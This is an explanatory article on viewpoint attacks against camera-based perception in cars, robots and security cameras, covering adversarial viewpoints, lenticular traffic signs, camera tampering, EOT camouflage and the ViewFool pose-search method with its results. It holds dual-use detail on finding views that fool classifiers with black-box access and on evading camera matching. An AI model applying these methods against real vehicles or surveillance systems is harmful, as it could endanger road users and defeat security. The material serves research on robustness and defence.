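# Viewpoint attacks on driving, robot and security cameras: how they could be misused and how the risk is assessed

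## Cameras, neural networks and camera position

A viewpoint attack is an attempt to make a camera-based AI system misread a scene by exploiting the camera's viewing angle. An attacker might arrange the angle, build an object whose appearance changes with the angle, or interfere with the camera itself. Self-driving cars, robots and security cameras all depend on software that identifies and locates objects in images, and this software often does worse on familiar objects at unfamiliar angles.

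The software is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network. A computer runs it on labelled example images, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can label new images, provided they resemble the training images. Viewpoint attacks depend on how closely the viewing angle of a new image must match the angles in the training images.

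### From image to brake pedal

Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen records a street with a van parked at the kerb. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, splits the next stage into detection, tracking and prediction. A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "van" or "cyclist". A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the van keeps the same ID number as the car approaches. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which extrapolates an object's motion and corrects the estimate when the next detection arrives. The prediction module forecasts where each tracked object will go.

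The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the controller turns these into commands for steering, throttle and brakes (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). If the van is in the way, the car slows or steers round it.

These modules pass very little information to each other. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) lists position, velocity, acceleration and distance among the usual contents. If an earlier module misses a van, the planner has no image to check, and Stratil and colleagues note that detection errors carry through tracking and prediction. Errors can also start in later modules, as happened in one case that involved no attacker. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, software in Waymo's robotaxis could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle if it sat at a persistent angle to the vehicle towing it.

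Some newer systems replace the separate modules with an end-to-end model, which takes in camera images and outputs a path, or steering and acceleration directly. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to this design to 2024. They also contrast Tesla's robotaxis, which rely on cameras alone, with Waymo's, which add radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). For viewpoint attacks, the difference in sensors probably matters more than the end-to-end design, because lidar can detect a solid object in the road even if the camera software misses or misidentifies it, and a camera-only car has no such independent measurement.

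A security camera system also starts with a detector that finds people or vehicles in the frame. The system may then raise an alarm, count them, or try to match a person across several cameras. A robot arm has to locate a cup before grasping it. Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Like an end-to-end driving model, it need not produce an explicit list of objects.

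### Six numbers for a camera

Camera pose means where a camera is and which way it points. Three numbers describe the position (forward or back, left or right, up or down) and three describe the direction: yaw (a turn to the left or right), pitch (a tilt up or down) and roll (a rotation about the line of sight). Viewpoint is the camera pose relative to the object in front of the camera, so moving either the camera or the object changes the viewpoint.

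Ordinary driving constantly changes the angle from which a camera sees an object. If the near rear corner of a parked van is 3 m to the side of the camera's path, it lies arctan(3/20), or about 9 degrees, off the car's heading when it is 20 m ahead. The angle is 17 degrees at 10 m and 31 degrees at 5 m. A car doing 50 km/h covers the 15 m between the first and last of these points in just over a second. If the van is 2 m wide and 5 m long, its side grows in that time from about a quarter of the van's visible width to nearly half. The network therefore has to handle a series of quite different pictures even though nobody has touched the van or the camera.

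To place objects on the road, the software needs each camera's position and orientation on the car, called its extrinsics, which engineers measure in advance. Many cars have several cameras, and a bird's-eye-view detector merges their images into one map of the surroundings as seen from above. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *NCGR* that when a camera has shifted, the detector projects a point on the map to the wrong place in the image and picks up features of something else.

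In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) took driving models trained with one camera arrangement and tested them on recorded drives, with the images re-rendered as if the cameras had moved. They measured the distance between the path each model planned and the path the car really took. For an existing model called World4Drive, this distance was 0.48 m with the original cameras, 0.83 m with a pitch change of 5 degrees, and 7.10 m with the cameras a metre further forward.

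The team's own model failed similarly on that last test, with an error of 6.61 m. When they kept the altered images but fed in the old pose numbers, the error fell to 0.51 m. So nearly all of the increase in this model's error came from pose numbers unlike those in training, rather than from the changed images. Large errors don't necessarily mean bad driving, though. A comparison model that receives only the car's own motion, and no images, scored 0.29 m in every condition and beat every camera-based model in the test, so a planner can evidently match a recorded path rather well without camera images.

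### Why rare views cause errors

People photograph things from convenient places. Even *Every9D-22M* (2026), a collection of 22.8 million images of everyday objects with coverage from all directions, has slightly more frontal views from a little above the horizontal. Training lowers the average error over the training images, so rare views have little effect on the network's weights. The network may rely on cues that work from the front, such as a car's grille and headlights, which are useless from above.

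In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the camera affects image recognition compared with other features of a scene. They rendered 3D models of objects from 100 classes, with 5,000 images per object, while varying nine factors that covered the camera, the lighting and the background. For 20 image-recognition networks, they recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class, so a negative margin means an error. Camera distance had the largest effect on average. The margin also fell disproportionately when the camera's elevation (its vertical angle) was very low or very high. Distance and elevation were among the three factors with the largest effects in all 20 networks, regardless of the network's overall accuracy.

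The team attributes this to distances and elevations that are "presumably underrepresented" in the training photographs, but did not test the explanation by varying the training set. Experiments that did vary it are consistent with the explanation, though their settings are more unusual. *MOO* (2026), a study of telling individual cattle apart, trained one model on each of eight bands of camera elevation. Every model did best in its own band and got worse as the gap widened. The drop was much larger for models trained on low views and tested on high ones than for the reverse. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) used radar images of vehicles instead of photographs. Accuracy was 83–89% at the training angles, but models trained at a single angle averaged 57.9% when tested 15 degrees away from it. Spreading the same amount of data over more angles did not help.

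People recognize objects in unusual poses much more reliably than neural networks do. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks the same pictures of rotated objects, with two possible names for each. People with unlimited time chose correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best vision-only network and 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network got them wrong, which biases the comparison against networks. On the remaining pictures, the best vision-only network still scored only 82%, while people scored nearly 100%.

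The one exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that handles text and images. It scored 97.7%, so the weakness is not inherent to neural networks. However, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Lie Routing Vision Language Models for View-Robust 3D Understanding* that models of this general type can still give inconsistent answers to the same question about the same object when the camera moves.

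### Adversarial examples and what an attacker knows

Errors on rare views can happen by accident, but someone can also look for them deliberately. Research on deliberately provoked errors mostly concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person has altered so that a model gets them wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the classic form, in which the attacker adds a change Δ to an image x and keeps the change below a small limit ε so that people do not notice it. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest ways to do this, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then shifts the value by ε in that direction. An attack is targeted if it aims at a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

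A change of viewpoint can also mislead a model. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) did not change the objects and varied only the six pose numbers, within limits meant to keep the objects recognisable to people. They call a view within these limits that misleads the model an adversarial viewpoint. Almost every pixel may differ from the ordinary photograph, so the small limit ε does not apply.

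The difficulty of an attack depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each change to the input affects the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, or less. Yan and Yin distinguish models that return a confidence score from those that return only a label. A score is far more useful to an attacker because it shows whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding. Dong and colleagues' method works without the weights, since it requires only sending images to the model and reading the results.

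An attacker who cannot query the target model at all may still prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial viewpoints transferred well between image classifiers. This fits with Galella and colleagues' finding that very different networks have the same weak camera positions.

### Trying out views on a computer

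Testing thousands of views of a real van with a real camera would take weeks. Dong and colleagues instead used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a technique introduced by Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues in *NeRF* (2020). A NeRF is a small neural network that stores a single object or scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it outputs a density (how solid the scene is at that point) and a colour, which can vary with direction so that shiny surfaces look right. To render a pixel, the computer follows a ray from the camera through it, samples points along the ray and adds up their colours, weighting each by how solid its point is and how much light gets past the points in front. Training starts from photographs with known camera poses. The computer renders the same views and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the rendered and photographed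 pixels. Once they match, it can render the object from poses that no photographer used. NeRFs are slow to train and render. For driving scenes, *InstDrive* (2025) instead uses a later technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from a cloud of soft coloured blobs and renders in real time.

The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own definition of success. Dong and colleagues tested their attack on 100 digital 3D objects, using a NeRF of each, and counted any wrong label as a success. Against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, one version of the attack succeeded on 98% of NeRF images taken from the single best viewpoint found for each object. The rate was 91% for images of the original 3D objects from those same viewpoints, because a NeRF does not reproduce an object exactly. It was 89% for NeRF images from a range of viewpoints around the best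 ones, which allows for imprecise camera placement. Viewpoints picked at random within the same limits produced errors 54% of the time, so the other three rates overstate the attack's effect unless they are compared with this baseline.

Some studies do not report a success rate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the pixels of the car ahead in recorded video and fed the result to the model behind OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system on sale to the public. When the car ahead was within 20 m, their strongest attack changed the estimated distance by 34 m on average, compared with 0.3 m for random noise. Calculating a success rate would require deciding how large an error is dangerous, which depends on the car's speed and how the planner responds to a wrong distance.

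## What counts as a viewpoint attack

A viewpoint attack is a deliberate attempt, successful or not, to cause an error through the camera's viewpoint. The three kinds use adversarial viewpoints, view-dependent objects and camera tampering. An error that would occur from any ordinary angle does not count, because the viewpoint is not its cause. This excludes much of the best-known work on fooling cameras with printed patterns.

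### Adversarial viewpoints

An adversarial viewpoint is one from which a model misreads an unaltered object that people still recognise. The object has to be unaltered because stickers or paint could otherwise explain the error. People have to recognise it because a model shouldn't be expected to identify, for example, a van too far away for people to make out. An adversarial viewpoint can exist without anyone knowing about it, and it becomes part of an attack only when someone uses it on purpose.

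Two early studies searched for such views of synthetic 3D objects, and their results appear to conflict. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) started from 102 rendered images that two image classifiers labelled correctly. They adjusted the object's rotation, position and colour, along with the lighting, while penalising large changes to the image. The attack succeeded on only 14 images against one classifier and 6 against the other. Changing the pixels directly, with the same number of search steps, succeeded on 99 and 102.

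In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) set no limit on how much the image could change. They rendered 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 other objects found near roads at random positions and rotations, with every angle equally likely. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83% of renders correctly when the objects stood upright at close range. In random poses, it labelled the median object correctly 3.09% of the time.

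The size of the permitted change probably explains most of the gap between the studies. Zeng and colleagues also made their task harder by training both networks further on renders of the same kinds of object and by picking the images the networks labelled most confidently.

The 97% figure is a poor estimate of how many views are adversarial, because random rotation produces many views from underneath and many of the sampled poses were much further away than the upright ones. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call labelling an object in an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task". Their sensitivity test, which started from poses the network got right and changed one pose parameter at a time, is more convincing. For a typical object, the smallest rotation that caused an error was about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw. Someone who recognised a fire engine would almost certainly still recognise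 it after a turn of that size.

The study's transfer figures also need to be compared with error rates on random poses. AlexNet, an older classifier, misread 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misread with high confidence. But in a separate test AlexNet also misread 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so the 99.9% figure is very little evidence that the two networks share particular weaknesses. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, misread 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misread.

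Both studies needed a ready-made 3D model of each object. Dong and colleagues later removed this requirement by building NeRFs from photographs, which let them search for adversarial viewpoints of real objects.

### Objects that change with the angle

A view-dependent object is made to cause the error by looking different from different angles. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues proposed such a traffic sign in *DARTS* (2018). It uses lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards that flip between two pictures when you tilt them. Narrow strips of two images alternate behind a sheet of tiny lenses, and each lens magnifies one strip or the other depending on where the viewer is. A driver was meant to see a harmless sign while a camera at a different height saw a different sign.

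The team tested three such signs indoors, photographing them from 1.9 m away with the camera at three heights. Their recognition software classified one sign as a 60 speed limit from the highest position and as "no passing" from the two lower ones. Its classifications of the other two signs changed in the same way, and it was highly confident every time. This attack requires no knowledge of the model because it depends on optics.

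The attack depends on a large difference in viewing angle. With the lenses that Sitawarin and colleagues used, the two lines of sight had to differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees. If a driver's eyes and a windscreen camera are half a metre apart, their lines of sight to a sign differ by about 1.4 degrees at 20 m. The difference reaches 12.5 degrees only when the car is a little over 2 m from the sign, which is far too late to matter. The indoor test therefore confirms the optical principle, but it is weak evidence that an attack could show different images to a driver and a camera in the same car. Two observers in quite different places, such as an approaching car and a person on the pavement, would reach the required angle much more easily.

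The lenticular sign is also a borderline case of perception error. As Sitawarin and colleagues point out, a person standing where the camera is would read the same sign as the camera does. The software correctly identifies the picture in front of it but gets the rule that applies on the road wrong, and the attacker has designed the sign so that people viewing it from other positions see something different.

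A viewpoint attack does not need special lenses. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed pattern for a vehicle's bodywork that looks different as another car drives past, so that the passing car's software infers movement that is not happening.

### Interference with the camera

Camera tampering means altering a camera's mounting, cover or optics so that it shows a false view. Most research on surveillance cameras uses three categories of tampering: covered, defocused and moved (Mantini and Shah, 2023, *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection*).

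Moving the camera is the clearest case, since it changes the viewpoint of everything in the frame at once. On a car, the picture may still be sharp while the stored camera position is wrong, which causes the misplaced projections that Pan and colleagues describe for bird's-eye-view detectors. Covering the lens in black paint fits the definition only loosely, because it blocks the view instead of falsifying it, and anyone who looks at the screen can tell that something is wrong. Partial covers and slight blurring are more deceptive because the software keeps producing results. Forging the video file after recording is a different kind of attack, since the camera recorded the scene correctly.

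### Patterns that work from every angle

View-robust camouflage is a pattern designed to fool a model from many angles. Like a view-dependent object, it involves a physical surface designed with viewing angles in mind. But a view-dependent object depends on the angle changing, while such a change may spoil an attack that uses camouflage.

The nuisance is considerable. An adversarial pattern that someone has calculated for a single picture often stops working after a small change of angle or lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary targeted attack searches for an altered image x′, close to the original x, that maximises log P(y | x′), where P is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y. EOT maximises an average over many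 possible pictures instead:

E over t in T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

For a solid object, x′ is the colour pattern on its surface. Each t is one combination of camera angle, distance and lighting, and t(x′) is the resulting picture of the object. T is the range of conditions the attacker wants to cover, and E is the average over that range. The term d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the pattern.

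To find a good pattern, the computer renders the object in a batch of random poses. It calculates how each part of the pattern should change to raise the average across those poses, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats with new poses mixed in.

An example with two angles shows why averaging helps. Suppose pattern A produces the attacker's label with probability 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while pattern B produces it with probability 0.5 from both. Ignoring visibility, the average natural logarithm of the probability is −2.3 for A and −0.7 for B. EOT therefore selects B, even though A almost always works from the front.

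Athalye and colleagues used full knowledge of the target model to design patterns for two 3D-printed objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. The model labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59, as another wrong object in 31, and correctly in 10. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Making a pattern work across a wider range of viewing conditions generally required a more visible change to the surface. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) still uses this method, applying it to changes of pose, distance and viewpoint, combined with changes of contrast and blur.

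Returning the camera to an ordinary viewpoint is a practical way to tell camouflage from a viewpoint attack, because with camouflage the error remains. The turtle is still classified as a rifle from the front, so it is not a viewpoint attack. An unaltered van that was misclassified in an awkward pose is recognised as a van again, and a camera that someone has turned works properly once it is turned back. For the pattern on the car body, the equivalent test is to stop the relative motion. The software may still misplace the vehicle slightly, but it no longer detects false movement.

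Designers of both viewpoint attacks and view-robust camouflage use EOT, so its use does not show which kind an attack is. Ju and colleagues use it in a viewpoint attack so that their pattern tolerates small errors in the vehicle's position. *DARTS* contains both viewpoint attacks, in the form of lenticular signs, and view-robust camouflage. For the camouflage, Sitawarin and colleagues altered ordinary logos so that software would keep reading them as traffic signs as a car approached.

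### Accident and misuse

On the morning of 1 June 2020, a Tesla travelling at around 110 km/h hit an overturned delivery truck on National Highway 1 in Taiwan. The Tesla's driver told police that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was on, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*. Neither driver was hurt. The truck was lying on its side across two lanes, and the car hit its roof, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) reports that traffic cameras showed another vehicle slowing and driving round the truck, so people could evidently see the obstacle.

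Two years earlier, Alcorn and colleagues had found errors when vehicles were in poses like the overturned truck's. One of their examples is a school bus on its side. The truck's pose is a plausible cause of the crash but not an established one, because the accounts rest on the driver's word and preliminary police findings. The car may have met an adversarial viewpoint, but the crash was an accident, since nobody overturned the truck to mislead the car.

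Suppose someone parks a truck askew on purpose. If the driver does this because the loading bay is awkward, any misreading that follows is an accident, even though the parking was deliberate. If the driver hopes that passing cars will misread the truck, the parking is a viewpoint attack, even if none do. If the truck just blocks the lane and the cars correctly stop behind it, it is an ordinary obstruction.

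Someone whose usual route to work takes them side-on past a security camera is not attacking it, however often the software fails to match them. If they learn about the failure and start turning side-on to exploit it, that is a viewpoint attack, even though the two recordings could be identical. It counts as an attack whether they want to steal something or simply avoid being tracked, though their motive matters for how anyone should respond.

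A camera knocked out of line is harder to classify, because researchers use "tampering" to cover more than deliberate attacks. Mantini and Shah include dust on the lens and strong winds that turn the camera. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, also treat tampering as a question of sensor health. That makes sense for a maintenance alarm, since somebody has to fix the camera whatever the cause. A knock can also go unnoticed. Their detector looks for sudden changes in brightness and texture and was not designed to catch a shifted view, and it raised an alarm in only 3 of 80 test sequences with one. A camera turned by the wind has a fault, but turning a camera counts as an attack only if a person does it to produce a false view.

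A burglar might also take advantage of a camera that is already misaligned. This isn't tampering, because the burglar hasn't touched the camera. If the camera still shows the burglar clearly but the software misreads the view, the burglar is using an adversarial viewpoint. If the burglar walks outside the frame, the weakness is a blind spot, because the software has made no recognition error.

In all these cases, misuse differs from an accident only in that somebody intended to cause the error. An investigator can't establish intent from an image and would need other evidence, such as repeated attempts or signs that someone had tested the system beforehand.

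Standards for cars make a similar distinction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise because a system does not perform well enough, which would include failing to recognise an overturned truck. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver relying too heavily on the system. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A truck deliberately positioned to deceive cars could therefore fall outside the standard, even if it looks the same to the software as one that overturned by accident.

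### Is it only poor generalisation?

If nobody has altered the object or the camera, "attack" may seem a dramatic name for poor generalisation, where a model does badly on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers' own descriptions partly support this objection. Alcorn and colleagues call unusual poses natural and "nonadversarial", then write about "adversarial poses" in the same abstract. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places their work on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation. Dong and colleagues turned the failures they found into ImageNet-V, a benchmark for generalisation to new viewpoints.

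When Alcorn and colleagues added poses of 30 objects that had caused errors to AlexNet's training images, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it was still 89.2%. The network had learnt what particular objects look like from many sides, but very little of that carried over to other objects of the same type.

The objection is right that the weakness is poor generalisation, but deliberately exploiting it can still be an attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. The input need not be special in any other way. For example, the wind can blow over a stop sign or a vandal can knock it down, and a car has to cope with the missing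 sign in either case.

The distinction matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a model misreads parked trucks at 1 in 1,000 of the angles at which they ordinarily stand. By chance, a car will misread about one in every thousand parked trucks it passes. An attacker who knows a failing angle can park a truck at it and cause the error in nearly every passing car that runs the model. Better training might cut both the failing angles and the accidental errors tenfold, but an attacker who finds one of the remaining angles can still use it just as reliably.

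The objection is stronger when failures are common. In tests by Dong and colleagues, random viewpoints already misled ResNet-50 more than half the time, so choosing viewpoints deliberately could not double the error rate. A system that fails this often needs fixing even if no one attacks it.

The objection does not apply to the lenticular sign, because the software already correctly reads whichever picture it sees. Training it to generalise better would therefore not prevent the attack.

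## How a computer finds views that a model gets wrong

A viewpoint attack that alters neither the object nor the camera can do harm only if the model gets some views wrong and the attacker can find one. ViewFool, a search method that Dong and colleagues published in 2022, tests both conditions by looking for a range of camera poses from which an image classifier mislabels a real object.

### From photographs to failing views

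The search starts with 100 pictures of the object from different sides. A computer trains a NeRF on them, then renders new views by varying the six pose numbers within fixed limits. In the main experiments, yaw could vary through a full circle, and the other two angles had ranges of 60 and 140 degrees. The camera started 4 units from the centre of the scene and could shift by up to 1 unit along one axis and half a unit along the other two.

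Even within these limits, people may not recognise the object. If a painting is seen exactly edge-on, nobody can tell what it shows, though the height and distance may be ordinary. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) calls this an accidental view, because the angle happens to hide the object's structure, and distinguishes it from an uncommon view, which is only rare in training data. A search that rewards errors will tend to find both. Dong and colleagues describe their images as recognisable but report no test with human viewers. Recognition might also depend on how long people look, since Ollikka and colleagues found that people who saw unusual poses only briefly did about as badly as the networks.

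ViewFool does not look for a single worst pose. It learns a probability distribution over poses, which is a bell curve for each of the six numbers, squeezed to fit within the limits. The computer therefore has to find twelve values, namely the centre and width of each curve. It chooses them to make this quantity as large as possible:

E over v in p of [ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p)

Here v is a pose drawn from the distribution p, R(v) is the image the NeRF renders from that pose, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. L is the loss, in this case the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1, and 0.01 gives 4.6. E averages the loss over p. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out p is, and λ sets its weight. The main experiments used λ = 0.01.

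Dong and colleagues improved the twelve values with search gradients, which work by trial and error. In each round, the computer draws 50 poses from the current distribution, renders them, runs the classifier on the pictures and records the losses. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the poses with high losses and adjusts the widths. The more obvious method, calculating backwards through the classifier and the NeRF how each value affects the loss, would have taken more than 300 GB of graphics memory for a picture of only 400 by 400 pixels.

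Suppose the distribution is centred on a yaw of 40 degrees, and the computer draws two poses, at 50 and 30 degrees, with losses of 3 and 1. Multiplying each loss by the pose's offset from the centre (+10 or −10 degrees) and averaging gives (3 × 10 − 1 × 10) / 2 = 10. The result is positive, so the centre moves towards larger angles. This example leaves out the squeezing step. After 100 rounds, the search has used 5,000 pictures of one object.

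The search uses the classifier's confidence scores, because the loss depends on the probability of the correct label, but it can run without access to the classifier's weights.

### What the entropy term does

Without the entropy term, the ideal distribution would shrink to the single pose with the highest loss, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. An attacker would have trouble using that pose, since nobody can place a hand-held camera or a parked van with perfect accuracy.

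Against the classifier ResNet-50, the entropy term raised the standard deviation of the yaw angles from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, while the share of pictures from the distribution that fooled the classifier fell only from 92% to 89%. A much heavier weight, λ = 1, added only about 2 degrees more and reduced the success rate to 77%. Dong and colleagues also simulated camera wobble by randomly shifting the best pose by up to 10% of each permitted range, and the attack held up better with the entropy term than without it.

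The second benefit of a spread-out distribution of poses is that the errors it finds should carry over to the real object. A NeRF makes small mistakes, such as a blurred edge or a false patch of colour, and a search for one worst pose may settle on one that fools the classifier only because of such a mistake. The classifier would then label a photograph of the real object from that pose correctly. A rendering mistake is unlikely to fool the classifier throughout a wide range of poses.

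The evidence for this second benefit is mixed. Without the entropy term, the best view fooled the classifier ViT-B/16 on 91 of 100 rendered objects and 77 of the originals, a gap of 14. With the term, the figures were 92 and 88, a gap of 4. For ResNet-50, the gap shrank only from 9 objects to 7. When the camera could shift but not rotate, adding the term widened the gap for both classifiers.

### How much the search adds

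The 100 digital objects in the main test included vehicles, food, furniture and street signs, all on white backgrounds. The success rates below were measured with the entropy term, and any wrong label counts as a success.

| Classifier and permitted changes | Random views (NeRF) | Learned distribution (NeRF) | Best view (NeRF) | Best view (original 3D model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, position only | 38% | 55% | 67% | 46% |
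| ResNet-50, rotation only | 52% | 84% | 96% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, both | 54% | 89% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, position only | 26% | 43% | 59% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16, rotation only | 46% | 79% | 91% | 85% |
| ViT-B/16, both | 48% | 82% | 92% | 88% |

ResNet-50 was wrong on 19% of the pictures used to train the NeRFs, which came from all round the upper half of each object. Its error rate rose by about 35 percentage points, to 54%, on random views within the attack's limits, and by about another 35 points on views from the learned distribution. Part of the first increase probably comes from flaws in the NeRF renderings, since the training pictures show the original object models.

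Comparing 54% with 98% is not quite fair to random sampling. The 98% is for one chosen view per object, while the 54% is an average over 100 random ones. An attacker who samples at random would also keep only the worst view. If each random view had an independent 54% chance of causing an error, five views would include at least one error 98% of the time. The chances are not independent, because the classifier may get one object wrong from nearly every view and another from almost none. Still, a fair test would compare ViewFool with the worst of 5,000 random views, and Dong and colleagues did not report one.

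The search clearly adds reliability over a range of poses. Random sampling may find an isolated pose that fools the model but stops working when the camera moves a few degrees. ViewFool found distributions of poses, often tens of degrees wide, in which nearly nine pictures in ten fooled ResNet-50. Such a range is much more useful to an attacker who has to position something in the street.

The search mostly found rotations that fooled the model, and its results were much weaker when it varied position alone. In that case, the best view fooled ResNet-50 for 46% of objects on the original 3D models, compared with 38% for random views in NeRF pictures. For ViT-B/16, the figures were 32% and 26%.

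Some of these rotations reveal little of an object's unfamiliar sides. When the team allowed only changes equivalent to tilting, shifting, enlarging or cropping a flat picture, the best view still fooled ResNet-50 for 85% of objects. The team also cut the rotation limits to a quarter of their full width, with no change of position, and the best view's success rate fell from 96% to 79%. An attacker who can't put the camera directly overhead, for example, may therefore still have plenty of views to choose from. Neither experiment included a random baseline, though, so it's unclear how much of the 85% or the 79% came from searching.

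### Tests with real objects

For the first physical test, Dong and colleagues took 100 phone photographs of each of eight objects: two warplanes, a school bus, a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe, an orange and a French loaf. They put white paper under each one, so the bus and the warplanes were presumably scale models. After running the search against ResNet-50, they filmed each object from around the best pose the search had found and tested 100 frames of the video.

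The attack fooled the classifier in every frame for four of the eight objects and in 81 to 99% of frames for three more. The classifier labelled the school bus a harmonica and the pineapple a plate. The attack failed in every frame for the orange, which is not very surprising because an orange looks much the same from all sides.

Frames from one short video closely resemble each other, so the experiment amounts to eight trials rather than 800. It also didn't include videos from random poses for comparison. If ResNet-50 had a 54% chance of misclassifying each object from a random pose, as it did with the digital models, it would misclassify seven or more out of eight about 6% of the time. The result is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the search carries over to real objects.

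A second test, without the white paper, used a chair and another keyboard, as well as a street sign and a traffic light outdoors. ViewFool found views of each object that fooled the classifier. In one photograph the classifier mistook the street sign for a cinema, and in another it mistook the traffic light for a canoe. Dong and colleagues show pictures from this test but give no success rates.

The practical concern in the slides by Dong and colleagues is that cars could fail to recognise vehicles from rare viewpoints, but their experiments differ considerably from driving. ResNet-50 chooses one of 1,000 labels for a whole picture, and labelling a forklift a rocking chair counts as the same error as labelling it another machine. A car's detector has to find a vehicle in a busy scene and estimate roughly where it is. The car might still brake if the detector got the type wrong. The plain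 backgrounds in the experiments also remove clues such as the road under a truck. Those clues could make recognition easier or, if the truck is in an odd place, harder.

*SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2018) trains a neural network to choose settings for a simulated environment so that another AI system does its job badly there. The network consistently produced failures in object detection, self-driving and drone racing, with only black-box access to the target system. The settings describe the environment in general, so these are not purely viewpoint attacks, but the same approach could search over camera poses. Because it measures performance on the whole task, it could ignore wrong labels that don't affect the driving. The attacker needs a simulator and a copy of the system that can run in it.

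### ImageNet-V and the models that came later

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-V, from these failures. It has 100 pictures of each digital object, all drawn from the distributions that ViewFool had learned against ResNet-50. The team tested 40 classifiers on it. Most were right on 70 to 80% of pictures from ordinary viewpoints, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer that had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same design. Training against small pixel changes, which helps with classic adversarial examples, did not produce good scores.

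Some models now score above that 50% ceiling. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tested several models that learn by matching pictures with captions and classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each possible label. The strongest, MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, scored 77.3% on ImageNet-V without any special training on viewpoints, and 66.4% on a harder successor, ImageNet-V+. OpenAI introduced the first such model, CLIP, in 2021, and its largest version in the comparison scored 60.3%. The 50% ceiling therefore partly reflected which 40 classifiers Dong and colleagues had picked.

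These scores overstate how safe the newer models are from attack. ImageNet-V contains views that ResNet-50 gets wrong. A model that scores 77% on it gets most of those views right, but it may well have weak spots of its own, which a new search aimed at that model would look for. Nobody appears to have published ImageNet-V scores for the leading models of 2026.

### Searching from a single photograph

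*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to search for views that vision-language models get wrong. These models take pictures and text and answer in words. The method, AdvDreamer, needs only one photograph of the object. Software cuts out the object, fills in the background behind it and guesses its full 3D shape. The computer then turns, shifts or resizes the object, and an image generator puts it back into the scene with suitable shadows.

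A search that rewards errors will favour pictures in which this guesswork has mangled the object, and the mangling then causes the error. Ruan and colleagues therefore trained a second network to rate how realistic and physically plausible each picture looks, and made the search reward high ratings as well as errors. This raised the plausibility score from 1.39 to 2.57 on a scale that runs up to 4, but made the attack slightly weaker.

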